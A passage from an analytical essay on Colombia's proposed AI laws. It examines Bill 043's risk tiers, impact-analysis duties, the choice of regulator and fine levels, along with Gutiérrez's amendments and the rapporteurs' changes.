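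Beatriz Botero Arcila, who teaches law at Sciences Po in Paris and co-founded the organisation FEDe. Colombia, was more worried about the burden on companies. In *Regulación de inteligencia artificial en Colombia*, published in July 2024, Botero Arcila judged the bills well-intentioned but over-inclusive, indeterminate and too burdensome for a young sector. A rule is over-inclusive if it catches conduct that does not cause the harm it is meant to prevent, and indeterminate if people cannot tell what it requires. The catch-all ban in Bill 200 is open to both objections. Each problem also makes the other worse, because a small company that cannot tell whether a broad rule applies has to pay for legal advice or drop the product, while a large one can absorb the cost.

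Her criticism is nearly the opposite of Flórez's, since closing the gaps Flórez found would mean more duties and fewer exceptions. A legislator could still follow both by regulating fewer uses more strictly. Gutiérrez agreed with part of Botero Arcila's concern. His slide listed market effects among the things legislators should study, and he insisted that regulating is not the same as prohibiting. But he did not think economic efficiency should decide the matter, because fundamental rights were also at stake, and he rejected relying mainly on ethical frameworks and self-regulation. He said that more than 200 such frameworks already existed worldwide and that some market problems would not correct themselves.

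## The government's AI bill of 2025 and the changes Gutiérrez proposed

The government filed its own general AI bill in May 2025 as Bill 442. After it lapsed, the ministers of science, information technology and education refiled it on 28 July as Bill 043, with about thirty members of Congress as co-sponsors. Its 41 articles covered the regulation of AI as well as research, schools, jobs and international cooperation.

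Gutiérrez's proposals on the bill are in the working group's submission of 26 March 2026, which attributes only a few of the amendments to him by name.

### What the bill required

The bill sorted AI systems into four levels of risk, much as the EU AI Act does. The table follows article 5 as filed, which appears in Gaceta del Congreso's *Informe de ponencia positiva para primer debate al Proyecto de Ley* (2025).

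| Level | Examples | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Critical risk | Subliminal manipulation, social scoring by public authorities, live biometric identification in public places | No general use, with exceptions for research, technical pilots and some urgent cases approved by a judge |
| High risk | Systems used in hiring, education, public benefits, policing, the courts or critical infrastructure | Legal, with checks before release, human oversight and an impact evaluation |
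| Transparency duties | Chatbots, deepfakes | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal or no risk | Everything else | Voluntary codes of conduct |

Article 6 required the implementer, the person or organisation that uses a high-risk system in its own work, to evaluate the system's impact. Before using the system, the implementer had to describe the system's purpose, risks, data quality, accuracy and arrangements for human oversight. It had to review this evaluation at least once a year and after any substantial modification.

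Article 7 would make MinCiencias the National AI Authority. The ministry would issue technical standards, keep the list of high-risk uses and give binding opinions on how risky a system is. Existing authorities would inspect companies and punish breaches. Penalties for private companies would range from a warning to a fine of up to 3,000 monthly minimum wages, a suspension of up to 24 months or the closure of the system. Cases against public bodies would go to the Procuraduría, which disciplines public officials.

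### Matching duties to roles

The bill used the term "AI responsible" (*responsable de IA*) for everyone who took part in any stage of an AI system's life, from design to use, if the system had one of several links to Colombia. The term therefore covered both the company that trained a model and the person who typed questions into it.

Gutiérrez proposed the term "obligated subject" (*sujeto obligado*) instead. According to the Mesa de Trabajo Multiactor, he argued that participants in a supply chain differ in how much they can influence a system's design and operation, so their responsibility should depend on what each did and on their role in the particular case. He thought this especially relevant to banks and the central bank, which may use systems they did not help design or train.

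Suppose a Colombian bank buys a credit-scoring model from a foreign company, and the model wrongly rejects many rural applicants because the training data included few of them. The seller chose the data and can retrain the model. The bank decided how much weight its loan officers give the score, and it can compare rejections by region. Under Gutiérrez's principle, the seller would be responsible for the poor data and the bank for failing to check the results.

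The new term would not achieve this by itself, since he kept the bill's definition. The bill already defined developers, providers, implementers and users separately, and article 5 made their duties depend on their role and their control over the risk. But *responsable* can mean "liable" in Spanish as well as "in charge", so the change could stop a court or an agency from reading the label as a reason to hold everyone liable. Specifying each role's duties would matter more, and the bill left much of that to later regulation.

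The small group that discussed the bill's general provisions wanted to keep the term "AI responsible". The submission lists the choice between the two terms as an unresolved disagreement.

### Impact analysis

Gutiérrez considered the bill's term for the study, *evaluación de impacto*, an inaccurate translation of "impact assessment". In the strict sense, an impact evaluation is done after a measure has been applied, to try to establish what it caused. The bill required a study of possible effects before anyone used the system, and he would call that study an "impact analysis".

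He also wanted the definition to include positive effects. For example, the bank's model might allow it to lend to people with no credit history, and a study that recorded only harms would omit this benefit. His wording needs a small correction because it refers to a process to "identify, analyse and mitigate" both positive and adverse effects, when only the adverse ones should be mitigated.

Gutiérrez would require the analysis only for high-risk systems. Article 6 already had this limit, but one of the bill's principles, article 3.3, required everyone involved with AI systems to evaluate their social, cultural, economic and environmental impacts. Read literally, this would require the bank to evaluate its spam filter as well as its credit model. Gutiérrez called the burden disproportionate, and the two articles were hard to reconcile. Article 10 also required a prior impact evaluation of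 AI systems in public administration without limiting this to high-risk ones, and none of his named amendments deals with that article.

The limit makes the list of high-risk uses very important. The EU treats credit scoring as high-risk, but article 5 did not mention it among the fields from which the National AI Authority would draw up its list. Those fields were only examples, so the authority could have added credit scoring. If it had not, the bank would have had no duty to analyse the model.

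#### Who does the analysis

If credit scoring were on the list, article 6 would require the bank, as the implementer, to assess the quality of training data it had probably never seen. Gutiérrez proposed letting the developer or provider do the analysis if the implementer agreed, because developers and providers know the system first-hand.

The main objection is that a company selling a model has little reason to look hard for its faults. A footnote to the submission cites María Lorena Flórez's 2024 warning about self-assessment under the EU Act, but her warning was about how companies classify their systems, which is a different task. Article 6 already relied on self-assessment, and a bank that wants to use a model also has an interest in a favourable result.

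The seller also may not know who applies for loans in Colombia or how loan officers use the score. It would be better for the seller to supply the parts on design, data and accuracy, and for the bank to test the model on its own applicants and write the part on human oversight. Gutiérrez's amendment would allow that division but not require it, and a small bank may have to accept whatever a large foreign supplier offers, so an outside check would still be useful. One of the small groups agreed on compulsory periodic audits by supervisors as well as by companies.

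#### When to update it

The bill did not define "substantial modification". Gutiérrez defined it as a change that creates new risks or makes known risks more likely or more serious. If the seller retrained the credit model on different data and it began to reject more rural applicants by mistake, the bank would need to update the analysis. A new screen layout would not normally count. The banking association, Asobancaria, had also complained about the missing definition, but it asked for technical criteria or thresholds. Those would be easier to apply, because under Gutiérrez's definition the bank has to study a change to some extent before it knows whether it is substantial.

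He would tie updates to these changes, not necessarily to a fixed annual date, so the bank wouldn't have to repeat the paperwork for an unchanged model. But a model can become riskier even if it is not modified, for example if the bank starts using it in a new region or if a recession changes who applies for loans. A professor at a public university wrote in the same submission that risk is dynamic and that classifying a system once is not enough. A short annual check of the results, followed by a full analysis only if they had worsened, would still avoid most of the repeated paperwork.

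The submission cites an input document called "Entregable 4" as the source for these amendments. It cites the same document for several other individual proposals, including a two-year delay for the high-risk duties and the use of a statutory law for the personal data provisions. It doesn't name the author of these other proposals, so they cannot safely be attributed to Gutiérrez.

### The hybrid model

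The small group on risk agreed on what it called a hybrid model. Developers, providers and users would have a risk-management system inspired by the European one, and the law would ban a closed list of practices. The group's examples were manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring by the state and the use of AI for structural discrimination. Its members insisted that the result should suit Colombia's institutions and level of technology and not be a "copy-paste" of the EU Act.

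A closed list would avoid the main problem with the catch-all ban in Bill 200, since companies could see in advance what was illegal. But Congress would have to amend the law whenever a new harmful use appeared. That seems acceptable for outright bans, and the EU did the same with the Digital Omnibus. The items on the list would still need careful drafting, because a term like "structural discrimination" could be almost as uncertain as the "significant harm" in Bill 200.

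Bill 043 had named some critical-risk uses, but only as examples, and it allowed exceptions for research. A member of the judiciary feared these exceptions would permit systems that violated the core of fundamental rights. Asobancaria objected to the uncertainty. Even the bill's sponsors described the category inconsistently. In *ABC del Proyecto de Ley*, a short guide to the bill, MinCiencias promised a prior review of critical-risk systems with no advance prohibition, although article 5 barred their general use.

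The group on risk disagreed about whether risk management should be compulsory from the start, with some members wanting it to be voluntary for now. The group was thinking of Colombia's anti-money-laundering rules, which also require companies to run risk-management systems. It considered those systems effective but too complex and disproportionately burdensome. Starting with voluntary rules would give small companies time to learn, but the companies most likely to cause harm might be the least likely to volunteer. A compulsory system for a short list of high-risk uses would address both concerns better.

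The submission's closing comparison also presents a closed list of high-risk uses as the working group's proposal, but the body of the document labels that proposal as one participant's view.

### The National AI Authority

The most common view was that MinCiencias should not be the National AI Authority. Participants in several small groups argued that the ministry would be "judge and party", because it would both promote and police AI. They also said it lacked specialised staff, testing facilities, a dedicated budget and independence, and that a change of government could disrupt its work. They found the bill's "binding recommendations" contradictory, since recommendations are by definition not binding.

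The alternative discussed at the eleventh session was a specialised agency attached to MinCiencias but with technical, administrative and financial autonomy. One participant gave the energy and gas regulator, CREG, as an example. A public-sector digital transformation unit preferred an entirely new body that would work across all three branches of government. The small group on governance also wanted the new agency to handle technical monitoring and a separate body, possibly the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce, to handle enforcement.

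The ministries had a reasonable case for their design. MinCiencias emphasised that existing bodies, rather than new ones, would supervise the law, and that companies would normally get guidance before a penalty. The rapporteurs argued that a single technical lead would prevent each sector from regulating AI in its own way and make the rules more consistent in a country with uneven institutions. A new agency would also take time to set up.

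Naming MinCiencias as the authority does not give it the capacity to do the work. The bill made all spending on the law subject to available funds, and the rapporteurs did not say how many specialists the ministry had or would hire. One professor estimated in the submission that a separate agency would cost 14,000 million pesos a year, a little under a fifth of the average annual cost of CONPES 4144. If the estimate is roughly right, a small agency is affordable, though a ministry with the same money could also hire experts. Money would not solve the conflict of interest, which the bill made worse by requiring the authority to promote innovation and competitiveness in the course of its duties.

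Columnist Viloria Núñez (2026), in *Regulación inteligente*, favoured technical leadership and coordination, with sector authorities keeping their powers. An agency could fit this model if it wrote standards and advised the authorities that supervise banks, hospitals or employers and already know their sectors. Asobancaria worried about duplication even under the government's plan, because the bill also created an intersectoral committee, an expert council and a committee for regulatory sandboxes.

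None of Gutiérrez's named amendments proposes a new agency. He had already discussed the Superintendence's capacity and resources in 2024. In footnotes to the 2026 submission, he linked the group's position to those earlier discussions.

### How large the fines were

The cap of 3,000 monthly minimum wages is about 5,250 million pesos at the 2026 minimum wage of roughly 1.75 million pesos. On the day Viloria Núñez's column appeared in August 2026, the newspaper *El Universal* listed the dollar at 3,063 pesos. At that rate, the cap is about 1.7 million dollars, or around 1.5 million euros if a euro costs 1.15 dollars.

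For a large company, the EU maximum is 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The fixed amount alone is about 23 times the Colombian cap. For a company with a turnover of 10 billion euros, the maximum would be 700 million euros.

The comparison makes Bill 043 look weaker than it was. The EU maximum applies to prohibited practices, and the Colombian authorities could repeat a fine for as long as the breach continued. They could also suspend a system or block it in Colombia, which might worry a foreign company more than a fine. Still, an authority may hesitate to take a step as drastic as blocking a widely used product, so it also needs a fine that large companies would notice.

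Gutiérrez added a footnote to the submission saying that the cap on fines, 5,250 million pesos, might be too low to deter large technology companies, but he did not propose a different amount under his own name. One small group agreed that fines should depend on the offender's income, while the submission's summary lists the cap as an open question. A percentage of turnover would be fairer for both large and small companies, since a fine of 5,250 million pesos could close a small Colombian firm.

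### What the rapporteurs changed

Senator Pedro Flórez and Representative Gerson Montaño signed the favourable first-debate report on 3 December 2025. They changed little of the bill's core, leaving the articles on scope, risk levels, impact evaluation and the National AI Authority as they were. Flórez had also co-sponsored the bill, which may help explain why they changed so little.

The rapporteurs stopped defining AI as a scientific discipline, a change some participants in the working group had wanted. They also corrected "dominated positions" to "dominant positions" in the principle on free competition. Gutiérrez had told the October session that he had worked in competition law since 2003 and had never heard the original expression. The group had also wanted the text to refer to the *abuse* of a dominant position, because holding one is not illegal, but the rapporteurs did not make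 that change.

The filed text already defined developer, provider, implementer and user, as Gaceta del Congreso shows, although the submission also counts these definitions as an addition by the rapporteurs that partly matched the group's proposals. The rapporteurs moved slightly closer to Gutiérrez's view of responsibility by rewriting the article on infractions to refer to the duties of each party's "respective role". But they kept the term "AI responsible" and adopted none of his changes to the impact study.

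Other changes made enforcement less clear. The rapporteurs deleted the article that gave the Superintendence of Industry and Commerce its supervisory role, although their explanation of the bill still described that role. They kept an infraction for systems of "unacceptable risk", a category absent from article 5. Asobancaria later pointed out this mismatch in the filed text. It also objected that existing systems would have no reasonable transition period. The law was to take effect on promulgation, while MinCiencias had two years to write the details, so companies could have had to comply with rules not yet written.

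The working group's submission reached Congress almost four months after the rapporteurs signed their report, so it would be unfair to say they rejected it. They could have learned of some proposals from the October session, but the submission itself could have influenced only the committee debate, which never took place.

### The bills that followed

Bill 043, which according to Revista Raya brought together more than thirteen earlier AI initiatives, lapsed on 19 June 2026. The new Congress has the Historic Pact's Bill 025 in the House and Senator John Amaya Rodríguez's bill in the Senate. Senator Flórez began the new legislature with 17 bills, mainly on health, transparency and consumer protection. Vargas, in *Senador Pedro Flórez radica 17 proyectos con énfasis en salud*, reports that seven of his bills had lapsed in the previous legislature.

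Semana reported in August that AI regulation is also on the agenda of Abelardo de la Espriella's government. If Bill 025 keeps MinCiencias as the National AI Authority, its authors, now in opposition, would be giving those powers to a ministry run by their opponents. The working group had warned about this kind of change of government, and it gives the Historic Pact a practical reason to reconsider an independent agency.

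Gutiérrez's amendments could be moved to the new bill with little rewriting, but the one on updates should be reconsidered. The unexpected behaviour he described on television in September 2026 can appear even when no one has modified the system, and his amendment would not require a new analysis in that case.
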